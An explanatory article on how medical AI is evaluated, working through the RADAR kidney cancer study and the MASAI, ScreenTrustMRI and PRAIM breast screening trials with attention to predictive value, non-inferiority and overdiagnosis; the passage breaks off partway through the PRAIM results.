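# AI in medical screening, diagnosis and vaccine development: documented benefits and safety questions

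## How medical AI and vaccines are tested, and what the figures mean

Medical AI is software that learns from past cases to recognise or predict disease, or to help design treatments and vaccines. To build a typical diagnostic system, developers collect thousands of mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs or hospital records, together with what doctors eventually found in each patient, and adjust a program until its output agrees with those findings. The program can then give a new image or record a score, usually between 0 and 1. People must choose the threshold above which the system raises an alert or flags a case, and decide what happens next, such as a second look by a radiologist, a blood test or a nurse checking on the patient.

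Some systems don't fit this pattern. Colonoscopy software draws a box on the screen around a possible polyp (a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer) while the doctor is still moving the camera. Language models, which are programs that produce text, give clinicians written advice without a score. In vaccine research, the output is often a design for a molecule, which researchers then have to make in a laboratory and test in animals and eventually in volunteers.

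Health services use diagnostic software for both screening and diagnosis. Screening means testing people who have no symptoms, nearly all of whom are healthy. Diagnosis starts with a patient who has a complaint, such as a lump or a persistent cough, and disease is far more common in that group. The same program can be useful in a clinic for patients with symptoms and close to useless in a screening programme, mostly because so few of the people screened have the disease.

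### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. A patient who tests positive wants to know how likely she is to be ill. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease, measures this, while sensitivity and specificity do not.

Suppose 10,000 women attend breast screening and 60 of them have cancer. A system with 80% sensitivity flags 48 of those women and misses 12. If its specificity is 98.5%, it also wrongly flags 1.5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, or about 149. Of the 197 women flagged, 48 have cancer, so the PPV is about 24%. About three in four flagged women do not have cancer, despite the high specificity, because women without cancer far outnumber women with it.

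The general formula, with prevalence standing for the share of tested people who have the disease, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Holding sensitivity and specificity fixed and changing only the prevalence gives very different results:

| People with the disease per 10,000 tested | Found | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
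| 1,000 | 800 | 135 | 86% |
| 60 | 48 | 149 | 24% |
| 6 | 5 | 150 | 3% |

The top row might describe patients whom a family doctor has referred with a lump, and the bottom row a screening programme for a rare cancer. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also differ between such groups. Tumours that cause symptoms tend to be bigger and easier to see, so a system tested on patients with symptoms will often miss a larger share of the small, early tumours in a screening population.

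Whether a PPV of 24% is good depends on what happens after a woman is flagged. Most people would accept about three false alarms for each cancer if flagged women came back for an ultrasound, but not if they went straight to surgery.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the programme lowers it so that sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 95%, the system finds 54 cancers, six more than before, and raises 497 false alarms, 348 more than before. That is 58 extra healthy women recalled for each extra cancer found. No formula can settle whether this is worthwhile, and a developer who quotes sensitivity without specificity leaves out the false-alarm rate. Milch and Lee (2025), in *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*, list better cancer detection and fewer recalls among the aims of using AI, but changing the threshold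 alone improves one at the expense of the other.

Researchers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a system scores a random sick person above a random healthy one; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC is useful for comparing systems, but it averages over every threshold, including many that no hospital would use, and it measures only ranking. If a fault cut every score in half, the AUROC would stay the same, but a hospital that sends alerts at scores of 0.4 or above would stop getting them for everyone who used to score between 0.4 and 0.8.

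Calibration is the match between a system's scores and how often patients actually have the disease. In a well-calibrated system, about 20 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.2 have the disease. Calibration matters most when a clinician reads the score as a probability and acts on it. It tends to get worse when a system moves to a hospital where the disease is more or less common than in the training data.

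All of these figures depend on knowing who is really ill. This is fairly easy to establish for people who are flagged, since they get a biopsy or further scan, but harder for those who are cleared. Doctors don't biopsy women with normal mammograms, for example, so researchers must wait to see who falls ill. Cancers that surface after a negative screen and before the next one is due are called interval cancers. A study with short follow-up will undercount them and overestimate sensitivity.

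### Kinds of study, from weakest to strongest

In a retrospective test, the cheapest kind, researchers run the system on stored scans whose outcomes they already know and count hits and misses. They can test a hundred thousand scans this way without affecting patients, and a system that fails here can go no further. But stored collections often include a far higher proportion of patients with disease than a real clinic sees, so a PPV calculated from them doesn't apply in practice. They also often come from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. A system can then score well by picking up local quirks that don't help elsewhere, such as the make of scanner a hospital uses for its sickest patients.

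External validation addresses that problem by testing the system on patients from places that supplied none of its training data. It is the basic check for distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or tune a system and the data it receives in use. The shift may come from a different scanner, an older population, or a hospital where doctors order blood tests earlier. One successful external validation shows that the system can work in one new setting, but doesn't guarantee that it will work at the next hospital, or at the same hospital after a software update to its scanners.

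The next stage is silent running, in which the system scores live patients as they arrive but no clinician sees the output. This exposes problems that don't show up in tidy archived data, such as laboratory results that arrive too late to be included in the score, missing fields in the record, and an alert rate that looked manageable as a percentage but amounts to forty alerts a night on one ward. Silent running gives realistic accuracy figures for that hospital, but it doesn't measure benefit to patients, because nobody's care has changed.

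In prospective use, clinicians see the output, so their behaviour becomes part of what researchers measure. One hazard is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence points against it. For example, a radiologist who would have recalled a woman for more tests may not do so because the software gave her a low score. Conversely, staff who have seen too many false alarms sometimes stop looking at the alerts. Testing the software alone reveals neither problem, so researchers can't work out how accurate a doctor will be with AI from the accuracy of each separately. A prospective study without randomisation also can't easily separate the system's effect from other changes. If a hospital finds more cancers in the year after it installs a system, the cause might be the system or the two radiologists it hired that year.

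A randomised trial removes that doubt by assigning patients at random to care with or without AI support, as the MASAI trial in Sweden did for mammography. With enough patients, the groups differ systematically only in the use of AI, so any difference in outcomes beyond what chance would explain comes from the AI. Randomised trials are slow and expensive, and the developer may have replaced the software by the time the results appear. A trial also tests specific software, used by specific readers under one country's rules for recall, so part of the evidence no longer applies if any of these changes.

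Besides a study's design, it matters what the study measures. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, separated two kinds of evidence in *Kidney cancer* (2025), its draft review of scans for diagnosing kidney tumours. Accuracy studies report sensitivity and specificity. "Test and treat" randomised trials follow patients through the test and later treatment, and report survival and quality of life. A very accurate test can still make no difference to survival or quality of life if treatment doesn't help the extra patients it finds.

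Many AI trials are non-inferiority trials, designed to show that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Suppose standard reading finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and the investigators decide beforehand to tolerate a loss of up to 0.5 per 1,000. They estimate the difference between the two groups with a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The new method passes if the worst end of that range is a loss smaller than 0.5. This design makes sense when the new method has some other advantage, such as halving the radiologists' workload. A method that passes may still be slightly worse, and how much worse depends on the margin the investigators chose. A trial that merely finds no significant difference hasn't shown non-inferiority, because a trial with too few participants can miss even a large difference.

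Screening results can also be misleading because of overdiagnosis, the detection of a real disease that would never have caused the patient symptoms or death. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosed cancer is confirmed by biopsy. The patient has surgery she didn't need, and researchers count her case as a success. Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed. Researchers can detect the problem only by comparing whole groups over years and finding that the screened group has more cancers but no fewer advanced cancers or deaths. A higher detection rate alone is therefore ambiguous. A drop in interval cancers is more convincing, since those tumours did go on to cause symptoms.

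### Thirteen kidney cancers out of thirteen

On December 4, 2026, *Nature Health* published a study of RADAR, a system that looks for kidney cancer on low-dose CT scans taken without contrast dye, the kind lung cancer screening already uses. Faisal (2026) reported in *Cambridge AI Detects All 13 Kidney Cancers* that University of Cambridge researchers trained RADAR on more than 1,300 paired CT scans and then ran it on scans from 3,999 people. It flagged all 13 confirmed kidney cancers, with a specificity of 93.4% and an AUROC of 0.983.

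The scans came from the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial, described in *Abdominal noncontrast Computed Tomography scanning to screen for kidney cancer* (Stewart, Godoy and colleagues, 2024). The trial offered an extra abdominal scan to current and former smokers aged 55 to 80 who were attending lung screening between May 2021 and October 2022. The trial was prospective, but RADAR read the scans afterwards and its output changed nobody's care, so its test counts as retrospective in the ranking above. A strength of the test is that the scans came from an actual screening population, in which cancer was as rare as it is in practice. *Automated Small Kidney Cancer Detection in Non-Contrast Computed Tomography* (McGough, Buddenkotte and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier Cambridge system, tested on only 64 scans, had 61.9% sensitivity and 92.7% specificity for small kidney cancers.

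RADAR found all 13 kidney cancers in the study, but it could still miss some in wider use. If its true sensitivity were 90%, meaning it missed one cancer in ten, the chance of catching 13 in a row would be 0.9^13, or about 25%. At a sensitivity of 80%, the chance would still be 5.5%. It falls to 2.5%, the conventional cut-off for the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, at a sensitivity of 75.3%. The interval therefore runs from about 75% to 100%, which rules out a poor system but doesn't distinguish a good one from a perfect one.

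The headline total of 4,000 people doesn't make the sensitivity estimate more precise, because sensitivity is calculated only from people with cancer. Specificity is calculated from the roughly 3,986 people without a confirmed cancer, so its 95% interval is narrow, from about 92.6% to 94.2%. To raise the lower limit for sensitivity to 95%, RADAR would need to find 72 cancers out of 72. At the rate of cancer in this group, that would take a study of around 22,000 people.

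Other evidence also suggests that the true figure is below 100%. RADAR picked up only four of eight further lesions that needed more assessment. Faisal reports that the four it missed measured 18 millimetres or less, and early detection is supposed to catch small tumours. The list of 13 also includes only cancers that somebody found, so it omits any tumour that both the radiologists and the software overlooked. Stewart and colleagues counted ten after six months of follow-up, and the other three presumably came to light later. RADAR did flag a 2.3-centimetre kidney mass that the original readers had missed, although that patient was already in follow-up by the time anyone reviewed the finding.

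The false alarms are the bigger practical problem. A specificity of 93.4% among 3,986 people means about 263 flags on people without confirmed cancer, though a few of these may be benign tumours that a doctor would want to know about anyway. Thirteen true cancers among about 276 flags gives a PPV of just under 5%. The Yorkshire radiologists did much better. Stewart and colleagues calculated that the trial had to screen 93 people to find one suspicious kidney lesion and 402 to find one confirmed cancer, so roughly one suspicious lesion in four was cancer. The comparison is a bit unfair to RADAR, because a fifth of participants needed an additional review of their images before the radiologists decided that no action was necessary. It still suggests that a radiologist would have to review RADAR's flags before anyone was sent for further tests.

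The PPV would be lower still outside this group. People eligible for lung screening have about 1.6 times the general population's risk of kidney cancer, according to *Cost-effectiveness of one-off upper abdominal CT screening*, an analysis of adding such scans to lung screening in England. If nothing else changes, dividing the prevalence by 1.6 lowers the PPV to about 3%.

Simulations in the RADAR study estimated that AI-supported kidney screening would cut costs by 44% and radiation exposure by 29%. The Cambridge team describes RADAR as a research result that needs larger validation studies. Even a flawless detector would not settle the main question about kidney screening, which is whether finding cancer earlier helps patients. *Acceptability of adding a non-contrast abdominal CT scan*, an interview study linked to the same kind of screening, reports that over a quarter of patients already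 have metastatic disease at diagnosis, which is the case for looking earlier, but that the benefit of starting treatment earlier "remains unknown". Some of the 13 cancers may have been overdiagnosed. Finding out would require a trial that compares deaths or advanced cancers in screened and unscreened groups.

### How vaccine trials work

Vaccines, like screening tests, are given to healthy people, so regulators tolerate little harm from them. A vaccine exposes the immune system to an antigen, a substance it learns to recognise, often a protein from the surface of a virus. The body responds by making antibodies, proteins that attach to the antigen, along with immune cells that remember it. Any antibody that attaches to the antigen is called a binding antibody, and one that also stops the virus infecting cells is called a neutralising antibody. Laboratories measure neutralisation by mixing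 a volunteer's diluted blood serum with virus, adding the mixture to cells, and seeing how far they can dilute the serum before the cells become infected. A vaccine can produce many binding antibodies but few neutralising ones, so a report that it "produced an antibody response" doesn't show whether those antibodies stop infection of cells. Neutralising antibodies are better evidence of protection, but still indirect, because for many diseases nobody knows what level is enough to keep a person well.

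Human trials come in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen healthy adults receive the vaccine, often at rising doses, while researchers watch for side effects and check whether antibodies appear. In phase 2, researchers test the vaccine in hundreds of people, including groups such as the elderly who may respond less well, and choose the dose and schedule. In phase 3, they randomly assign thousands or tens of thousands of people to the vaccine or a comparison injection and count who falls ill. If 100 of 15,000 people get the disease in the comparison group and 10 of 15,000 in the vaccine group, the vaccine has prevented 90% of cases, so its efficacy is 90%. The arithmetic of the 13 kidney cancers also applies to safety. When none of n people has a given side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n. If none of 40 volunteers in phase 1 has a serious reaction, the true rate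 could still be as high as one in 13. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people in phase 3 has one, the rate could still be as high as one in 5,000, which in a national campaign could mean thousands of patients.

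## Breast screening in Sweden: the MASAI and ScreenTrustMRI trials

In most European screening programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, a practice called double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. This small gain requires twice as many readings, nearly all of them of healthy breasts, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader, so that only one radiologist would read the rest.

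### How MASAI divided the reading

The trial ran within Sweden's national screening programme at four sites in the south-west, from April 2021 to December 2022. Women aged 40 to 80 took part unless they opted out, which only 172 of 106,106 did. After each mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. Neither the woman nor the radiographer who took the images knew which.

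In the AI group, the commercial system Transpara (version 1.7.0, by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical) scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The developer had calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but in the trial only 7.2% got a 10. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots in the image. Radiologists saw the score from the start but switched on the marks only after reading the images without them. The software flagged about the top 1% as "extra high risk", and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software failed to produce a score for 342 women, whose mammograms got the standard double reading.

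In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, and the second saw the first's verdict. The same 16 radiologists worked in both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Doubtful cases in either group could go to a consensus meeting.

The investigators deliberately showed radiologists the score before the images, which risks automation bias. They expected radiologists to recall fewer healthy women when they knew a mammogram had scored low, and to look harder when they knew it had scored 10. Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the bias did no harm, though they warned that over-reliance could grow with time. But the false-positive rate doesn't count cancers missed because of a low score, which are found months or years later.

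### Three analyses, three outcomes

Lång and colleagues published the interim safety analysis in 2023, covering the first 80,033 women. Because single reading might miss cancers, the investigators had set a minimum of 3 detected cancers per 1,000 women, below which they could stop the trial. This minimum was low, since the programme usually detected 5 per 1,000 and could have lost a third of those cancers and still exceeded it. The AI group was far above the minimum, with 244 cancers among 39,996 women (6.1 per 1,000), compared with 203 among 40,024 (5.1 per 1,000) with standard reading. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), so the finding at that stage was that detection hadn't dropped. The number of readings fell by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. The investigators didn't time the radiologists, but at an assumed 50 mammograms an hour, the reduction would save 4.6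 months of one radiologist's work.

The same analysis broke down the AI group by score:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 490 mammograms with the extra-high-risk flag contained 136 of the 244 cancers in the table. The table counts only cancers that radiologists found, so it may make the software's sorting look better than it is. In earlier retrospective tests of the same software version, only 45% of interval cancers, which surface between screens, had scored 10 at the preceding screen. The rest had lower scores, and MASAI gave mammograms with those scores to a single reader.

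In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) analysed detection among everyone in the trial. They counted 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the standard group. The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), at 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers, so it had only seven more false alarms, 772 compared with 765. It also required 44.2% fewer readings.

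The gain in detection was smaller at the interim stage, at 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that it grew because the radiologists were learning to work with the software and had come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the increase. Subtracting the interim counts leaves 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group among the last 13,000 or so women in each, a ratio of about 1.6. Because these numbers are small, the confidence interval runs from about 1.1 to 2.2, which includes the interim ratio of 1.2.

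*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final analysis of the trial's primary outcome, the interval cancer rate. The analysis included 105,915 of the 105,934 women randomised. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

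### Eighty-two interval cancers against 93

The rates correspond to 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), or 12% fewer. The investigators had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, because AI would save radiologists' time. The interval's upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met the criterion for non-inferiority.

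The trial narrowly met its main target. Two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit of the confidence interval above the maximum allowed, 1.20.

The trial would have shown that AI-supported reading was better only if the whole confidence interval had been below 1.00. The data are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or roughly 60 to 110 cases compared with 93 in the standard group. The p-value was also inconclusive, at 0.41. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about four out of ten trials.

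Much of the publicity left out this distinction. The Lancet's press text, reproduced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), states that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12%. It also quotes Lång attributing a fall in aggressive or advanced interval cancers to earlier detection. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel called the 12% reduction nonsignificant but still concluded that the data confirm a role for AI in mammography. A trial would need about 1.2 million women to have the usual 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction. England's new AI screening trial is planned to include nearly 700,000, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

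MASAI still supports using the software to save work. Its results indicate, within the stated margin, that a screening programme short of radiologists can cut readings by 44% without missing many more cancers. They don't support removing radiologists altogether, as Gommers pointed out, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

The higher sensitivity with AI is statistically significant, but most of the increase comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 338 of 420 (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without. Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Extra detection therefore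 accounts for 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points, and whether that benefits women depends on which extra cancers were found.

### Early detection or overdiagnosis

Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start. By the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the standard group. The AI group had 76 more at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards, a net excess of 65. If AI-supported reading had only brought forward the diagnosis of cancers that were about to cause symptoms, the totals would have been about equal within two years. Chance may explain part of the excess. The rest must be either cancers found early, whose counterparts in the standard group will be found at a later screen, or overdiagnosis.

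Combining the counts in the 2025 and 2026 papers shows which types of cancer make up the excess. In situ cancers are still confined to the breast ducts or lobules where they began. Luminal A is the invasive subtype with the best prognosis.

| Type of cancer | AI: at screening | AI: interval | AI: total | Standard: at screening | Standard: interval | Standard: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
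| In situ | 68 | 7 | 75 | 45 | 4 | 49 |
| Invasive, luminal A or unclassified | 172 | 32 | 204 | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Invasive, more aggressive subtypes | 98 | 43 | 141 | 77 | 59 | 136 |
| All | 338 | 82 | 420 | 262 | 93 | 355 |

In the bottom category of invasive cancers, the totals are nearly equal, 141 and 136, but radiologists using AI caught more of them at screening and fewer surfaced later. This pattern is consistent with genuine early detection, but the numbers are small. The most striking subgroup result, a drop from 59 to 43 interval cancers, has a confidence interval from about half as many to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

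The other 60 of the 65 excess cancers are in situ, luminal A or unclassified. Slow-growing tumours are the most likely to go unnoticed until the next mammogram and also the most likely never to cause harm, so the subtype data can't distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis.

At screening, the AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of up to 20 millimetres (226 against 168), mostly between 11 and 20 millimetres, and 46 more that hadn't reached the lymph nodes. Overdiagnosis is hard to rule out for small tumours, so a better test is whether fewer women had a large one. Across screening and interval cancers combined, 82 women in the AI group had a tumour above 20 millimetres, against 96 in the standard group. That is 15% fewer, but the difference is again within the range of chance (roughly 37% fewer to 14% more).

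Hernström and colleagues address concerns about overdiagnosis mainly with the in situ cancers. Low-grade in situ disease, the classic overdiagnosed cancer, did not increase, with three cases in each group. Of the 21 extra in situ cancers of the duct lining, 12 were high-grade and likely to become invasive. The researchers concede that the other nine, of intermediate grade, could add to overdiagnosis. The invasive cancers are less reassuring on this point than their summary suggests. Pathologists grade invasive tumours from I to III by how abnormal the cells look, and grade I tumours tend to grow slowly. Of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I (100 against 67).

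Two earlier technologies show why it is important to be strict about this. In one study that Lång and colleagues cite, conventional computer-aided detection, an older generation of marking software, raised detection of in situ cancers by 34% with no matching rise in invasive cancers. Other studies found that it produced more false alarms. MASAI's results were clearly better. Digital breast tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram, finds more cancers than ordinary mammography but, as Lång and colleagues note, hasn't convincingly reduced interval cancers.

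Later screening rounds should help show whether the extra cancers were found early or overdiagnosed. Lång and colleagues raise the possibility that a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers when first used, after which detection levels off. If the extra cancers were early finds, women from the AI group should have fewer cancers at later screens, and the standard group's total should catch up. If they were overdiagnosed, the gap would be permanent. It is currently about 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women screened, a rough upper limit on extra overdiagnosis. The European panel regards detection of the small, node-negative invasive cancers as a real benefit. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that none of the three analyses had overdiagnosis or death from breast cancer as an endpoint, and treats the effect on both as unknown. Sánchez's position is better supported, because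 although the subtype figures make it likely that some of the extra detection was useful, nobody can yet say how much.

### Sixteen radiologists and one version of the software

Radiologists read all the mammograms at one unit in Malmö, and the images came from one make of machine. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms. They also recalled relatively few women, about 21 per 1,000 in the AI group. The figure in the German PRAIM study was about 37 per 1,000, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

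Despite the instruction to recall almost every woman with the extra-high-risk flag, the radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them. Hernström and colleagues credit the low false-positive rate partly to this willingness to overrule the software. Less experienced readers might lack the confidence to do so, and using the same software could then lead to many more false alarms.

ScreenPoint has since updated its software from version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on stored mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score did not improve (44.5% against 45.0%). A programme that adopts the current version would therefore send more of the visible cancers to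 two readers, but these results give no particular reason to expect fewer interval cancers than in MASAI. The MASAI investigators plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that they can run them through updated software. That is a sensible check on the scores, but it can't show how radiologists would have responded to them, which was the point of running a trial.

The investigators did not record race or ethnicity because Swedish clinics, for privacy reasons, don't collect them. Up to 35% of the population invited to screening has an immigrant background, so the trial probably included a varied group of women, but no one can use its data to check whether the software missed more cancers in some racial or ethnic groups than in others. Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density (the share of the breast made up of glandular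 and connective tissue, which can hide tumours on an X-ray).

In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez listed most of these limits and added that the trial lacks long-term outcomes and cost-effectiveness results. Lång advises screening programmes to introduce AI cautiously, with tested tools and continuous monitoring. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society, not the developer, paid for the trial.

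### ScreenTrustMRI: a scan after a normal mammogram

Some tumours barely show on a mammogram, and having a second radiologist read the image won't help find them. MRI is more sensitive, but it is too expensive to offer to everyone and trained staff are scarce. The ScreenTrustMRI trial, at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, used AI to choose who should get an MRI.

*AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes the design of the ScreenTrustMRI trial. Research software called AISmartDensity analysed the mammograms of 59,810 women whom radiologists had cleared and estimated each woman's risk of having an undetected cancer. It classed 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, in which half were offered an MRI scan and half continued with ordinary screening. The investigators followed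 them for 27 months.

The main outcome was "early detection failure", defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The measure leaves out small cancers without spread, so a method can't improve its score just by finding more of them. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI in Breast* (Hall, 2026) reports that, in the results published in The Lancet on November 30, 2026, failures occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without the MRI offer and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. Interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000, which accounts for most of the difference and makes the result more convincing than a drop in tumour size alone would have been.

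Each group had around 650 women, though, so these rates amount to about 17 failures against 3. MRI almost certainly helped by this measure. The best estimate is a fivefold reduction, but a rough calculation from those counts gives a range from about 1.6-fold to 18-fold.

Which women the software selects for MRI matters as much as the scan itself. Hall compares ScreenTrustMRI with DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, where interval cancers fell by 4.1 per 1,000. DENSE also did well in relative terms, with interval cancers more than 80% lower among women who had the scan, according to *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening*. AISmartDensity selected a group of women with more hidden cancers than the DENSE group, so the benefit per scan was greater.

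The trial's first report, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim and colleagues, 2024), includes details of the false alarms. CancerNetwork's *AI-Based Score May Detect Missed Cancers After Negative Mammography* gives its figures as 64.4 cancers per 1,000 MRI scans, with cancer in 37.9% of the women whose scans looked suspicious and in 50.7% of those who had a biopsy. Per 1,000 scans, that is about 170 suspicious results, including 106 false alarms, and about 63 biopsies that found no cancer. Roughly 11% of the women without cancer had a false alarm, compared with 1.5% for mammograms in MASAI.

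Combined with the 2026 results, these figures imply that avoiding one early detection failure takes about 47 MRI scans, five false alarms and three biopsies of healthy women. Many health services would accept this trade-off. The figures also raise the question of overdiagnosis again, since MRI found about 64 cancers per 1,000 scans and prevented about 21 failures per 1,000 women. The next mammogram would presumably have found some of the other cancers while they were still small, and some might never have been found.

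Offering MRI to the high-risk group would not end late diagnosis either. Just under 3 per 1,000 of the 55,255 women whom the software had put at low risk had failures, about 160 in total. If all 4,555 high-risk women had the scan and responded like the trial's volunteers, they would have about 97 fewer failures, around a third of the roughly 280 overall. But fewer than three in ten of the flagged women took part, and volunteers may well differ from the rest.

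A study in JAMA Network Open found more early-stage cancers with MRI than with mammography in high-risk women but no reduction in advanced cancers, which is another reason for caution about what MRI screening achieves, according to AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026). The Karolinska researchers stress that they need longer follow-up to learn whether their approach affects deaths, and that its cost-effectiveness has yet to be studied. AISmartDensity has no regulatory approval for clinical use. All the women in the trial came from a single hospital. Two of the trial's authors co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging, the Russian physician Хусаинов (2026) reports in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*.

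## Breast screening AI in Germany and the United Kingdom

Germany's PRAIM study covered far more varied conditions than MASAI. It included 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, 119 radiologists, 12 screening sites and machines from five manufacturers, between July 2021 and February 2023. It wasn't a randomised trial, and the radiologists' habits nearly spoiled the comparison, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Some of the authors work for Vara, the Berlin company that makes the software.

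### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

The German programme also uses double reading. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman. Vara's software tags the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, and in PRAIM these were 56.7% of all scans. It also provides a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If the radiologist reads one of these scans unaided and judges it clear, and only then, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts a second look.

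In PRAIM, this alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That claim is probably too strong, because a second radiologist was reading the same scans independently. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers.

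The normal tag could cause automation bias, in which radiologists trust the software and miss cancers. Radiologists see the tag before they look at the images, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged scans, compared with 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor an alert. The software also scored the control group's scans, which allows a rough check. Among scans it rated normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 without the AI viewer and 20 in 154,891 with it. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 with it. The gap is just within the range of chance and may partly reflect which scans radiologists chose to read with the software, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. Even if automation bias caused the whole gap, the roughly 16 missed cancers would be far fewer than the 204 found after radiologists accepted alerts.

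### When radiologists choose which scans get AI

Radiologists in PRAIM decided scan by scan whether to use Vara's viewer, and a scan counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it. During the study, the investigators learned that some radiologists were choosing according to the tag, reading the "normal" scans in Vara's viewer and then switching to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer lacked a useful zoom function for part of the study, and because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the scans in the same program.

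As a result, the AI group had too many easy scans (59.4% rated normal, against 53.3% in the control group), and the control group had more than its share of cancers. A direct comparison would understate how many cancers radiologists find with AI.

To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated each scan's propensity score, meaning the chance that its readers would use AI, given who they were and whether the software had rated the scan normal. They then used overlap weighting, which weights each scan by its chance of being in the other group. For example, if a pair of radiologists used AI for 80 of 100 normal-tagged scans, each of those 80 counts as 0.2 of a scan and each of the other 20 counts as 0.8, so both groups contribute 16. If the pair used AI for 30 of 100 untagged scans, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and both groups contribute 21. After weighting, the groups contain the same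 mix of easy and hard scans, read by the same people. Scans read by radiologists who always or never used AI get almost no weight, since they offer no comparison.

The adjustment made a big difference:

| | With AI, unadjusted | Without AI, unadjusted | With AI, adjusted | Without AI, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
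| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

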